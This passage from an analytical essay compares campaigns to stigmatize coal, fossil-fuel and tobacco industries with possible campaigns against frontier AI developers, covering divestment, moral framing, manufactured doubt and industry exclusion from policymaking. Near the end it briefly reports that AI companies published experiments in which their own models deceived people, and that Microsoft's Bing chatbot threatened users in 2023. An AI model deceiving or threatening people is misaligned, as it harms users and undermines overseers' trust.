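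These large effects contradict a forecast by Ansar and colleagues that other lenders would quickly replace any banks that left, except in countries with small financial markets. Green and Vallee attribute the difference mainly to the number of banks involved. The banks that adopted coal policies had previously provided about 60 percent of the industry's debt. By contrast, when the US Justice Department pressed a small group of banks to drop certain kinds of customers, those customers borrowed elsewhere.

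Two findings weaken the case somewhat. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) studied bank policies against mountaintop-removal mining and found no meaningful change in average lending or in mining. They suspect banks announced the policies under pressure to look green. In Green and Vallee's study, five banks account for 88 percent of the weight behind the main estimate, so the result depends heavily on what happened to those banks' customers.

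The effect on the climate was also small. Green and Vallee first estimated that banks' coal exit policies had prevented one gigaton of carbon emissions between 2015 and 2021, but warned that the estimate ignored emissions from whatever replaced the coal. The 2025 journal version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* lowers the figure to 0.62 gigatons. Burning coal releases about 15 gigatons a year.

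Either stigma or financial risk could explain why the banks left coal. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, which favours a move away from fossil fuels, argues in *200 and Counting* that financial institutions were recognizing climate change as a financial risk. But Green and Vallee found that a bank's size and social responsibility ratings predicted its coal policy, while the size and past growth of its coal business did not. Jamet and Bousquet, who studied 111 banks in 31 countries, likewise found that a bank's exposure to coal and its profitability made no difference. The bank's home country did matter, especially how much that country depended on coal. This suggests that large, visible banks responded to outside pressure where their home countries depended less on coal.

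### Coal, oil and gas since 2013

Ansar and colleagues predicted that coal companies would suffer most from divestment, because they were small, their shares were harder to sell and their pollution was easier to see. In 2013 Peabody, the largest coal producer listed on a Western exchange, was worth about $4.9 billion, roughly one-eightieth as much as Exxon. It filed for bankruptcy in 2016, as the forecast implied, but mainly because of cheap natural gas and its debts. The divestment campaign contributed only a little. World coal production kept growing, mostly in Asia, where Western banks and activists have less influence.

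As predicted, divestment did little direct damage to oil companies. Exxon was worth about $407 billion in mid-2013. Its value fell to well under half of that when oil demand collapsed in 2020. It recovered fully in 2022, when Exxon made a record profit of $56 billion after Russia invaded Ukraine. Oil prices moved its shares far more than divestment plausibly could have. Natural gas seems to have escaped most of the stigma, and in 2022 the European Union allowed some gas power plants to count as sustainable investments.

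Ansar and colleagues' political forecast is harder to judge. They thought a ban on drilling was unrealistic and a carbon tax was the best hope. The United States still has no national carbon tax, and some American states have passed laws to punish institutions that divest. But several European governments decided to phase out coal power, and Britain closed its last coal plant in 2024. It is uncertain whether divestment helped, since coal was also losing to cheaper gas and renewables. Ansar and colleagues were right that stigma would not threaten the survival of the fossil-fuel industry as a whole.

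### Who pays for frontier AI

Green and Vallee's work suggests asking how much an industry needs outside money and how easily it can replace the people who provide it. Some AI developers need little outside money. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, generated about $125 billion in cash from its operations in 2024, mostly from advertising. If every university in the world sold its Alphabet shares, the company could still train models with its own money.

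Selling AI stocks would also cost investors much more than selling coal stocks did. At the end of 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia made up about a quarter of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. In 2013, oil and gas made up 11 percent of the index and coal almost none. Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that socially conscious investors keep their shares and vote for change, but this would not work well at Alphabet or Meta, where the founders control most of the votes.

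OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed because they have relied on outside money to pay for training, raised by selling new shares to selected investors in private rounds. An investor who refuses to take part withholds cash from the company, while selling an existing Exxon share takes no cash from Exxon. But the largest backers have been technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which want the models for their own products and are unlikely to be ashamed of their stakes. Venture capital firms, the Japanese company SoftBank and the sovereign wealth funds of Gulf states have provided much of the rest, and none of them looks like an easy target for a moral campaign.

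Both companies have also prepared to list their shares on a stock exchange. A listing gives campaigners a better opportunity, because pension funds and universities then have to decide whether to hold the shares. Companies also rely on banks and law firms to prepare the sale, and Ansar and colleagues note that investors often shun a company that tries to do without them. A campaign could press these firms before the sale, when a delay would cost the most. Once the shares were trading, the campaign would face the same kind of neutral buyers as the one against Exxon.

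Debt for data centers is the closest parallel to coal. Data centers cost billions of dollars, and a few lenders can provide most of the money for one. In late 2025, JPMorgan and MUFG were leading a loan of about $38 billion for data centers that Oracle planned to use for OpenAI. Meta raised about $27 billion for a data center in Louisiana, and one bond investor, Pimco, reportedly took most of the debt. A coal plant can run for decades, but AI chips become outdated within several years, so developers have to keep raising money for new ones.

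Lending to AI companies differs from lending to coal companies in important ways, though. Technology companies with excellent credit can sell bonds to thousands of investors, and private lending funds compete with the banks. The effect on coal appeared only after lenders that had provided most of the industry's debt adopted restrictions, and no comparable group has restricted lending to AI. A bank would also have trouble defining which AI lending to restrict. Barclays could limit the share of a company's revenue that comes from coal, lowering the limit from 50 percent in 2020 to 10 percent in 2030. But a data center may train a powerful new model one month and process hospital records the next, so the bank would need to know how its customer used the chips.

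No large investor appears to have excluded frontier AI developers as a group on moral grounds. Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager that was among the first to sell coal shares, sold its stake in the data-analysis company Palantir in 2024, but it objected to the possible use of Palantir's products in the occupied Palestinian territories, not to AI itself. Some people who might have been expected to lead a first wave of divestment invested instead. In 2021, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, led the first large funding round for Anthropic, which had promised to develop AI carefully.

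The indirect route may be more promising, because investors value AI companies largely for profits that they expect many years from now. Suppose the invented company earned nothing for ten years and 100 a year after that. A one-in-five chance of a law that would halve its earnings from year ten onwards would reduce its value by 10 percent, compared with less than 5 percent for a company that was already profitable. A rise in the discount rate from 8 to 8.5 percent would also reduce its value more, by about 10 percent instead of 6. If investors believed that governments might restrict the training of more powerful models, OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore find it harder to raise money even before any law passed. So far, though, investors have kept paying more for these companies while critics called for such restrictions.

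## Moral frames that cast an industry as rogue

Investors fear a law against an industry only if they think voters or politicians might want one, and campaigners try to create that demand partly by how they describe the industry. A moral frame is a description that assigns blame for a harm and implies a remedy. Saying that smokers lack willpower implies that they should quit, while saying that cigarette companies addict children implies that the government should act against the companies. The harshest frames include claims about what an industry knew, what it intended and whom it hurt.

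### Merchants of death

The phrase "merchants of death" entered American politics in the early 1930s, when many people regretted that the country had fought in the First World War. Helmuth Engelbrecht and Frank Hanighen used it as the title of a 1934 bestseller about the arms industry, and the title probably reached many more people than the book's argument did. According to CFR Education's *Primary Sources from the Interwar Neutrality Debate*, Engelbrecht and Hanighen argued that arms makers and bankers had manipulated the United States into the war to protect their profits. The American Conservative's *Merchants of Death* describes the book as more even-tempered and says it denied that arms makers alone were to blame for war.

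The slogan "merchants of death" implied that arms makers knew what their shells did to soldiers and wanted wars because wars sold shells. A Senate committee led by Gerald Nye investigated the second claim from 1934 to 1936, questioning more than 200 witnesses in 93 hearings. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the committee found ample evidence that the industry had profited heavily from World War I, but little evidence that it had conspired to draw the United States in. Congress still passed laws, starting in 1935, that banned arms sales and later loans to countries at war. These laws also reflected a wider wish to stay out of Europe's conflicts, but the episode suggests that a moral frame can help produce legislation even when one of its main claims is wrong.

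Critics condemned the owners of munitions factories but rarely the farmers who grew cotton for explosives. Having other businesses did not protect a company from blame. The Nye Committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) lists DuPont among several large military suppliers that mainly made civilian goods. Critics still called DuPont a profiteer, although it had lowered its prices during the war. Google and Microsoft may therefore face stigma even though most of their products have nothing to do with superintelligence.

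Larry White used the same phrase, "merchants of death," as the title of a 1988 book about the American tobacco industry. Cigarette companies are accused of intentionally addicting people and lying to them, not of wanting them to die, since they lose sales when customers die. The claim that they knew about the harm is much stronger than the claim about the arms makers' supposed conspiracy, because the cigarette companies' own documents support it.

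### McKibben's rogue industry

In July 2012 Bill McKibben, the founder of 350.org, published "Global Warming's Terrifying New Math" in Rolling Stone. The Center for Global Development's *Terrifying New Math and Old Politics* (2012) sets out his three numbers. Governments had agreed to limit warming to 2 degrees Celsius. To have a reasonable chance of doing so, the world could emit at most another 565 gigatons of carbon dioxide by 2050. Burning all proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would release 2,795 gigatons, almost five times as much. McKibben concluded that the fossil-fuel industry had become a "rogue industry" and "Public Enemy Number One".

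This argument does not depend on a conspiracy, because the companies listed the reserves in their accounts and planned to sell them. The harm would follow from ordinary business success. Activists later added the accusation that oil companies had known about climate change and misled the public. Activists named the world's poor as the main victims, and Harvard faculty members who supported divestment cited an estimate of 150,000 deaths a year.

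McKibben's Rolling Stone article also moved blame away from drivers. As Common Dreams' *Bill McKibben's Rolling Stone Article Was a Hit* (2012) explains, the usual story was that people burn petrol because they like it, just as they drink Coke. McKibben blamed a handful of companies that would lose trillions of dollars if governments put a price on carbon. An Edinburgh student told Ferns and colleagues that this shift mattered because people who blame themselves for climate change will drive less and recycle more, but won't put up a fight.

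### Apartheid for the campaigners, tobacco for the companies

Ferns and colleagues studied how activists turned this accusation into a stigma. They collected 342 texts by climate activists, 648 news articles from June 2012 to December 2017 and 231 texts by politicians, investors, celebrities and institutions that had divested. They also interviewed 13 people. They noticed that activists used their two favourite comparisons for different purposes, almost always comparing themselves to the opponents of apartheid and the fossil-fuel companies to the tobacco industry.

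Ferns and colleagues call the comparison between fossil-fuel divestment and the anti-apartheid movement a "deep" analogy. A student who wants her college to sell its Exxon shares does not look much like someone resisting a racist government, but in both cases ordinary people confront a powerful institution that profits from injustice. The comparison transfers the anger and pride of the older struggle to the new one, and it is most persuasive to people with some tie to the anti-apartheid movement. Archbishop Desmond Tutu called for an "apartheid-style boycott" in 2014, and the former Irish president Mary Robinson said the divestment campaign reminded her of her student days.

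The tobacco comparison is a "surface" analogy because tobacco and fossil-fuel companies visibly resemble each other, in that both sell a dangerous product. Anyone can understand it. One activist said that the campaigns against smoking had "done the work for us". Campaigners made posters that replaced a factory smokestack with a cigarette, and a 350.org spokesman said he wanted Americans to see fossil-fuel companies as they saw Philip Morris, as merchants of death. Activists also avoided singling out BP or Exxon and always spoke of "the fossil fuel industry", which encouraged people to overlook differences between companies.

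Together the two analogies produce what the researchers call a moral dualism, a contest between good and evil with no middle ground. Some sympathetic institutions repeated the analogies, such as the British Medical Association, which compared owning fossil-fuel shares to treating smokers while investing in tobacco. Others adopted only the moral judgment, such as the Rockefeller Family Fund, which divested in 2016 and called Exxon's conduct "morally reprehensible".

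The study is a good account of what activists said, but it cannot show that the analogies changed anyone's mind. It also uses a loose test of influence, counting a World Bank president's call to end fossil-fuel subsidies as a sign that the stigma was spreading, although economists had long opposed those subsidies for other reasons.

The most useful lesson for AI is how activists dealt with the near-universal use of fossil fuels. Opponents pointed out that the economy runs on fossil fuels, while smoking is an indulgence. The activists mostly ignored this difference or described the world as addicted, which cast users as victims. A campaign against AI companies could do the same, but it would also need its own deep analogy. Ferns and colleagues suggest that Occupy Wall Street failed to stigmatize banks partly because it did too little to establish its own moral standing. This is speculative,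 but it fits the theory that a label spreads more easily when the accuser has high status.

### Miller, Soares and the protest groups

The fullest case for stigmatizing AI developers comes from Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), he predicted that public anger could delay AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what a human mind can) by cutting off four things that developers need:

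- Talented researchers would leave for fields such as gaming or cybersecurity.
- Investors would treat AI like tobacco or pornography, and a stigmatized laboratory would contaminate a parent company such as Google.
- Chip makers, banks and law firms would refuse to deal with AI companies.
- Governments would find bans easier to pass, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War.

The evidence on divestment suggests that Miller expects too much from investors. His argument about talent is stronger. He points out that scientists in controversial fields, such as behaviour genetics, have learned to tolerate hostility, whereas AI researchers are used to admiration. But many AI researchers live and work among their peers, whose approval may matter more to them than contempt from strangers.

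In 2023 Miller took no position on whether a backlash would be good, but by 2025, in *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working*, he was demanding one. He argues that people judge whether a threat is real partly by whether those who warn of it condemn the people responsible, as a parent would condemn someone he thought was endangering his children. A campaigner who says a company may kill everyone but speaks politely of its staff therefore seems not to believe his own warning. Miller wants developers to face shame and ostracism, and then to be able to redeem themselves by blowing the whistle on their employers. He also argues that police and soldiers will not enforce a ban on superintelligence unless they think the ban is morally right.

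Miller wrote the plea in reply to Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares asks people to state plainly how dangerous they think AI is. He thinks they can do this politely, and his argument does not depend on casting anyone as a villain. He objects when people who fear superintelligence talk only about terrorists using AI to make bioweapons because that sounds more respectable.

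Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A friend who helped draft it thought a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares thought a stronger one might have. He describes the bill as little more than a requirement for annual safety reports, though it also required developers to be able to shut a model down. He argues that politicians saw an ordinary dispute about regulating a new industry because nobody proposes annual reports to prevent human extinction. He admits that the veto fits both views.

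Nate Soares's other evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book privately had endorsed it publicly. Endorsing a book is also much less politically risky than voting for a ban.

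PauseAI, a protest group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, uses language closer to Soares's. It asks governments to agree to pause the training of the most powerful general-purpose models, and its name refers to an activity rather than anyone's character. In June 2025 its members held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office and accused the company of breaking a promise about safety testing. Stop AI, a smaller American group, has blockaded OpenAI's offices and wants a permanent ban on AGI. In the discussion of *Likelihood of an anti-AI backlash*, one participant proposed more lurid descriptions, such as "playing Dr. Frankenstein", alongside "recklessly endangering all of humanity".

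### Whether "reckless" fits

American criminal law often defines recklessness as the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A driver can be reckless without wanting to hit anyone. "Reckless" is therefore a better accusation than "merchant of death" against an AI company, which would gain nothing from human extinction and whose staff would die too.

The claim that the industry knew of the danger is unusually strong for AI in one respect, because the heads of several leading AI companies have publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. But tobacco companies had evidence of actual deaths, not just of a risk. The size of the AI risk is also disputed. Soares wrote that hardly anyone who had studied the question thought it was really small, and a reader replied that he had met educated skeptics who put it at 1 percent or less. Developers also argue that the risk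 is justified because a less careful rival would otherwise build the same thing, an excuse any company in a race could use.

McKibben argued that disaster would follow if fossil-fuel companies succeeded at what they were trying to do, and opponents of superintelligence make a similar argument about AI companies. McKibben could multiply known reserves by their known carbon content, but no one can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence because it does not exist.

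Showing victims is the hardest part of applying the tobacco frame to AI. The "Truth" campaign piled up 1,200 body bags to represent one day's deaths from tobacco, but most of the deaths that AI campaigners fear lie in the future. Miller expects the backlash to start with present harms, such as unemployment, sexual uses of AI and violence. But laws against those harms might satisfy people angry about lost jobs or fake pornography, and they might not go on to oppose the training of more powerful models.

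Warnings about the future can still have some effect. In three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed some participants headlines about catastrophic risks from AI. The headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which remained greater. The headlines were about AI in general, so it is unclear whether calling a company reckless would make anyone less willing to work for it or buy from it.

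### Objections to calling developers evil

Harsh language may alienate the insiders whom campaigners most need. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI, replied in the discussion of *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* that such tactics did not make him want to talk to the people using them. Other participants had already brought up Adolf Eichmann. When another participant warned that calling people evil cuts off communication with them, Miller answered that a decade of friendly dialogue had failed to slow the companies down, and that high salaries help researchers ignore their doubts. Even if he is right about the dialogue, stigma could drive out the researchers most sensitive to criticism and leave the companies with those who worry least.

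The same participant proposed telling researchers that their work is evil without calling them evil, because people can give up their work more easily than they can change their character. This approach resembles Mahood's decision to target the tobacco industry rather than smokers, and it sacrifices little that a campaign needs. Miller rejected the proposal because he holds individuals responsible for taking the money.

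A small group that calls other people evil may also discredit itself. One critic described this as a "moral duel" in which onlookers must decide which side is bad. When only 1 percent of people support the accusers, onlookers will usually side against them. His example was militant vegans who call meat-eaters murderers. Miller replied that polls already show widespread concern about AI, and that people only need to learn how many others share it. Another participant added that most people eat meat but few build AI, so the accusation insults far fewer people. Both replies have some force, but people can worry about a technology without being ready to shun those who make it. The critic also noted that the public learned about cigarettes from doctors and about warming from climatologists. Many of the recognized experts on AI work in the industry or have close ties to it.

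The most serious worry is violence. Miller rejected it in 2023 because it is "almost always counter-productive" and makes activists lose their moral superiority. That argument may persuade a movement's organizers, but it is less likely to restrain a lone reader whom they have convinced that particular people are about to kill his children. In 1993 a man murdered David Gunn, a Florida doctor whose face abortion opponents had put on "wanted" posters. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after a reported threat from a man who had been associated with Stop AI. Neither case proves that activists' words caused the man's actions. But a campaign that condemns companies and their training runs identifies fewer potential targets for such a person than one that condemns individual researchers. The campaigns against tobacco and fossil fuels mostly managed without naming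 individual employees.

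## Manufactured doubt and the exclusion of industry from policymaking

The accusation that an industry knew about the harm it caused is the part of a moral frame that is hardest to dismiss as abuse, because internal documents can prove it. The tobacco companies' files did prove it, and they showed how the companies had kept the public unsure. Historians call this manufactured doubt, the practice of paying to make settled evidence of harm look unsettled. Its exposure gave health campaigners an argument for keeping cigarette companies away from the officials who write tobacco policy.

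### The Plaza Hotel and the research committee

By late 1953, at least five published studies of large groups of people had linked smoking to lung cancer, according to *Written Direct*, the historian Allan Brandt's testimony for the US government in its case against the cigarette companies. That December the cancer researcher Ernst Wynder reported that more than half of the mice he had painted with cigarette tar grew tumours. Time and Reader's Digest covered the research, and cigarette sales and tobacco share prices fell.

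Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, invited his competitors to the Plaza Hotel in New York on December 14. Company heads had stopped meeting as a group in 1939 because of a price-fixing case, but every major company except Liggett attended. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, they wanted a publicity campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette'". John Hill, whose public relations firm Hill & Knowlton they were about to hire, thought a campaign that merely called the harm unproven would look self-interested, so he advised them to pay for research instead.

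Two weeks later the companies approved the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. In January 1954 the committee placed an advertisement in 448 newspapers, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in which the companies said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promised to help pay for research. The committee's first chairman was Timothy Hartnett, a retired president of Brown & Williamson, who had written the day after the Plaza meeting that one of the roughest problems would be "how to handle significantly negative research results". Its executive director came from Hill & Knowlton and had no scientific background. Meanwhile, the companies' own chemists were finding the evidence the committee said did not exist. By 1959 Alan Rodgman of R.J. Reynolds had identified about thirty hydrocarbons of a suspect type in cigarette smoke, eight of which caused cancer in mice.

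The committee did pay for real science. Under its later name, the Council for Tobacco Research, it claimed in 1986 to have spent more than $130 million on nearly 2,600 papers. But *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) notes that most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The people who awarded the grants, often lawyers, rejected proposals that accepted that nicotine was addictive and looked for projects that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. Peer review offers little protection against this kind of doubt, because a careful study of bird-keepers can be true and still help a cigarette company. The grants also looked good in court. In a 1990 Mississippi trial, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

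The tobacco executives had a model in the sugar industry, which had set up its own research foundation in 1943. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954.

The most famous sentence about the strategy, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal to print a defence of smoking in the company's cigarette advertisements. The proposal described doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The sentence is weaker evidence of an industry-wide plan than people often assume, because it comes from one company and SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* offers only a guess about who wrote it. A 1972 memorandum by Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, is stronger evidence. SourceWatch quotes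 Panzer telling the institute's president that for nearly twenty years the industry had relied on "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

Brandt was an expert witness for one side, the government, in *United States v. Philip Morris*, but the judge largely agreed with him. The 1998 settlement with the states had already closed the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, the judge's 2006 ruling barred the tobacco companies from rebuilding them.

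### Exxon's forecasts of global warming

Activists who said that Exxon knew about climate change mostly relied on memos. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes instead examined how accurate the company's forecasts were. They reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists. Twelve of these predicted future temperatures, and together they contained 16 separate projections, the earliest from 1977. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with outside researchers.

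The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019, in two ways. One was simply the warming per decade. A forecast can fail that test because its authors guessed wrong about how much coal and oil people would burn, even if they understood the climate perfectly. The other test therefore measured warming against the change in radiative forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap. Where a document gave only carbon dioxide concentrations, the researchers used a standard formula:

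forcing = 5.35 × ln(later concentration ÷ starting concentration)

Doubling carbon dioxide gives 5.35 × 0.693, or about 3.7 watts per square metre. The researchers called a projection accurate if it did not differ statistically significantly from the observations.

Supran and colleagues found that 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate. On average, the company's scientists expected 0.20 degrees Celsius of warming per decade, give or take 0.04, which matches what academic and government scientists were predicting. They also scored each model's skill, with 100 percent for a perfect forecast and zero for one no better than predicting no warming. The company's models averaged 67 to 75 percent, again about the same as independent ones. The company's scientists had also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000.

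Two of the three researchers have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported divestment campaigns. Their involvement matters less here than it would if they had been interpreting memos, because anyone can check old forecasts against the temperature record. Calling the forecasts "accurate" is slightly generous, since wide error margins make a forecast hard to contradict, but the company's margins were about as wide as everyone else's.

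A bigger weakness of the comparison with tobacco is that Exxon did not hide its science in the way that cigarette companies hid theirs, since five of the 12 documents were published papers. Exxon is accused of contradicting that science in its public statements. In an earlier study, Supran and Oreskes found that most public communications by Mobil and ExxonMobil promoted doubt. But Mobil was a separate company until it merged with Exxon in 1999, so its advertisements from before then are weak evidence of what Exxon's managers believed. The case is stronger for statements made after the merger. ExxonMobil has repeatedly denied that its record shows deception.

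### Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty

Governments used to treat cigarette companies as partners. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) describes how British ministers took advice from a committee that included scientists nominated by the industry, and relied on voluntary agreements that the companies regularly broke. The first agreement, in 1972, provided for "health hints" on cigarette packs, such as advice to leave a long stub. Health warnings became compulsory only in 1991, and covered 6 percent of the pack. A strategy document from 1989 shows that the companies knew voluntary agreements did not work. The companies promoted these agreements to head off legislation and gain access to governments.

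Researchers began publishing studies of the tobacco industry's internal documents in 1995. Negotiations on the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control started the next year, and the treaty took effect in 2005. More than 180 countries have joined, though the United States has not. Article 5.3 legally obliges members to protect their health policies on tobacco from the industry's commercial interests. Non-binding guidelines adopted in 2008 explain the article and are based on the premise of a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health policy.

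Under the guidelines, governments should reject partnerships and unenforceable agreements with tobacco companies. They should ensure officials have no conflicts of interest, require the companies to supply accurate information, and give them no preferential treatment, even when the state owns them. They should also denormalize activities that the companies describe as socially responsible.

The guidelines still allow officials to meet companies, but only openly and when "strictly necessary" for regulating them. For example, a health ministry could ask a cigarette maker how quickly it can print new warnings, but should not ask how large the warnings should be.

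A campaign group, the Global Center for Good Governance in Tobacco Control, scores how well countries comply with Article 5.3. Health organizations in each country use public information to answer 20 questions, such as whether the government accepts the industry's help in drafting policy. Scores range from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more interference. In the 2023 index, which covered 90 countries, Brunei had the best score, 14, and the Dominican Republic had the worst, 100. More countries had worsened than improved. Gilmore and colleagues report that interference has also increased in Britain, although it remains among the best at applying Article 5.3. Companies increasingly work through front groups, and they also approach ministries other than health, where officials often know little about the rule. One flaw in the index is that governments that publish their meetings give critics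 more evidence of interference to find.

Excluding tobacco companies from policymaking probably made strict laws easier to pass and harder to weaken, but a country can evidently reduce smoking without it. Gilmore and colleagues call Article 5.3 an essential foundation for progress against smoking, yet by their own account British regulation accelerated from 1991, well before the treaty existed, which suggests the article played a smaller role. Smoking also fell steeply in the United States, where tobacco companies can still lobby openly.

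### Fossil-fuel lobbyists at the UN climate talks

No equivalent of Article 5.3 applies to the UN's annual climate conferences. Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition that wants such a rule, counted more than 1,600 fossil-fuel lobbyists at the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, or about one in 25 participants. Campaigners had counted 503 in Glasgow in 2021, 2,456 in Dubai in 2023 and 1,773 in Baku in 2024. These figures depend on a broad definition of a lobbyist and vary partly with the size of the conference.

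The UN has relied on disclosure instead. Since 2023, participants have had to state whom they represent when they register. For Belém, the UN also asked who was paying for their attendance, but the request did not cover members of government delegations. This is a serious gap, because governments bring oil company staff, as France and Norway both did in Belém.

Few members of the tobacco treaty have a large stake in cigarettes. The climate talks work by consensus, and many of the governments involved own oil companies or depend on oil revenue, so expelling the lobbyists would leave many of the same interests represented. The head of the United Arab Emirates' national oil company presided over the Dubai conference, which had the highest count of lobbyists of any year. But that conference also produced the first agreement at these talks to call for a transition away from fossil fuels. The number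 of lobbyists at a conference is therefore a poor guide to what it will decide.

### Industry money in AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies influence research on AI much as tobacco companies influenced research on health. They use the tobacco literature to identify four goals of industry funding for academics: to look socially responsible, to sway universities, to shape the questions scientists ask, and to find academics who might be useful. They look for the same pattern in the technology industry.

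From 2015 on, at least two large technology companies bought the highest level of sponsorship at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, every year. Of its workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019, all but one had an organizer who worked, or had recently worked, for such a company. The exception, on financial services, featured the heads of AI at big banks. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others also founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to study the effects of AI on society. The human rights group Access Now later left, saying the partnership had not changed its corporate members' behavior.

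Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money biases research whatever the donor intends. They do not claim that the companies set out to corrupt anyone, and they point out that the tobacco industry's intentions are known only because of litigation. Google has made a similar argument about funding, dismissing the work of a nonprofit critic because a rival, Oracle, had funded it.

The comparison works less well for research on the dangers of AI. The tobacco council paid scientists to study causes of disease other than smoking, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have published experiments in which their own models deceived people. Much less of that research would exist without the companies, because few universities can afford to train or closely study the largest models.

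AI companies control which of their findings come out. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) complain in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing an account of what had gone wrong. This would be hard to call manufactured doubt, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence than the company has.

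### Demands for more evidence

Casper and colleagues focus mainly on the phrase "evidence-based AI policy", which came into use during the fight over SB 1047, the California safety bill vetoed in 2024. Members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote in a letter that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. To show how familiar this argument is, Casper and colleagues print three unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess which concern AI. One comes from the members' letter, one from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, and one from a 1990 paper against climate action.

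The paper also criticizes an article by 17 researchers that called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching rules. The article did not disclose that five of them, including a vice president at Meta and several company founders, had ties to AI companies. A later note said that some authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. The incomplete disclosure was poor practice, but it does not make the article's argument wrong.

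People who rightly want more evidence and people who are stalling say similar things, so the resemblance between the quotations proves little. The tobacco companies called for more research when several large studies and their own chemists already pointed to harm. By 2024 no AI model had killed large numbers of people, and some independent academics also thought estimates of catastrophic risk were guesswork. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who uses the phrase as part of one camp.

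The better argument in "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" is that demanding evidence before regulating can be self-defeating. If governments wait for evidence before requiring companies to report what their models do, the evidence may never appear. The paper proposes 15 goals for rules meant mainly to produce information. This suggests that support for such rules is a fair test of whether a skeptic is honest or manufacturing doubt. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who demanded empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, partly passes. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law, supported by Anthropic, that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

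### Companies that announce the danger themselves

In March 1954 George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, told tobacco distributors that if the company thought its product harmed customers, "we would stop business tomorrow". By contrast, in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and they went on building more powerful models. No tobacco executive of the 1950s gave a comparable warning about cigarettes, and observers disagree about why AI executives warn about their own products.

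The most charitable explanation for AI executives' warnings about AI is that they believe them. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He helped found OpenAI later that year, so he published this view before he had models to sell.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) thinks warnings that AI could cause extinction are a diversion. In 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, politicians were worried about discrimination and deepfakes. He argues that talk of extinction made those problems look small and let AI companies suggest that only they could control what they had built. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the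 companies' language and praising voluntary rules.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly timing, and he doubts that the executives planned any of this together. The final AI Act also contained special duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, which would be surprising if the diversion had succeeded. In survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe did not reduce participants' concern about present harms. Politicians may react differently, but Kayser-Bril offers little evidence that they did.

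The computer scientist Cal Newport's *Dear AI Companies* responds to a report on self-improving AI systems that Anthropic published in June 2026. Newport calls AI companies' warnings "doom trolling" and treats them as cynical publicity. He compares them to Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing while less careful carmakers exist. If the companies believe their warnings, he writes, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else; otherwise, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

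This dilemma leaves out a possibility. An executive may think there is a 10 percent chance of disaster and that his company can lower it by staying ahead of a worse competitor. He could be wrong, or fooling himself, without lying. But Newport holds him to the standard that Weissman claimed to accept in 1954, which most people would apply to a carmaker.

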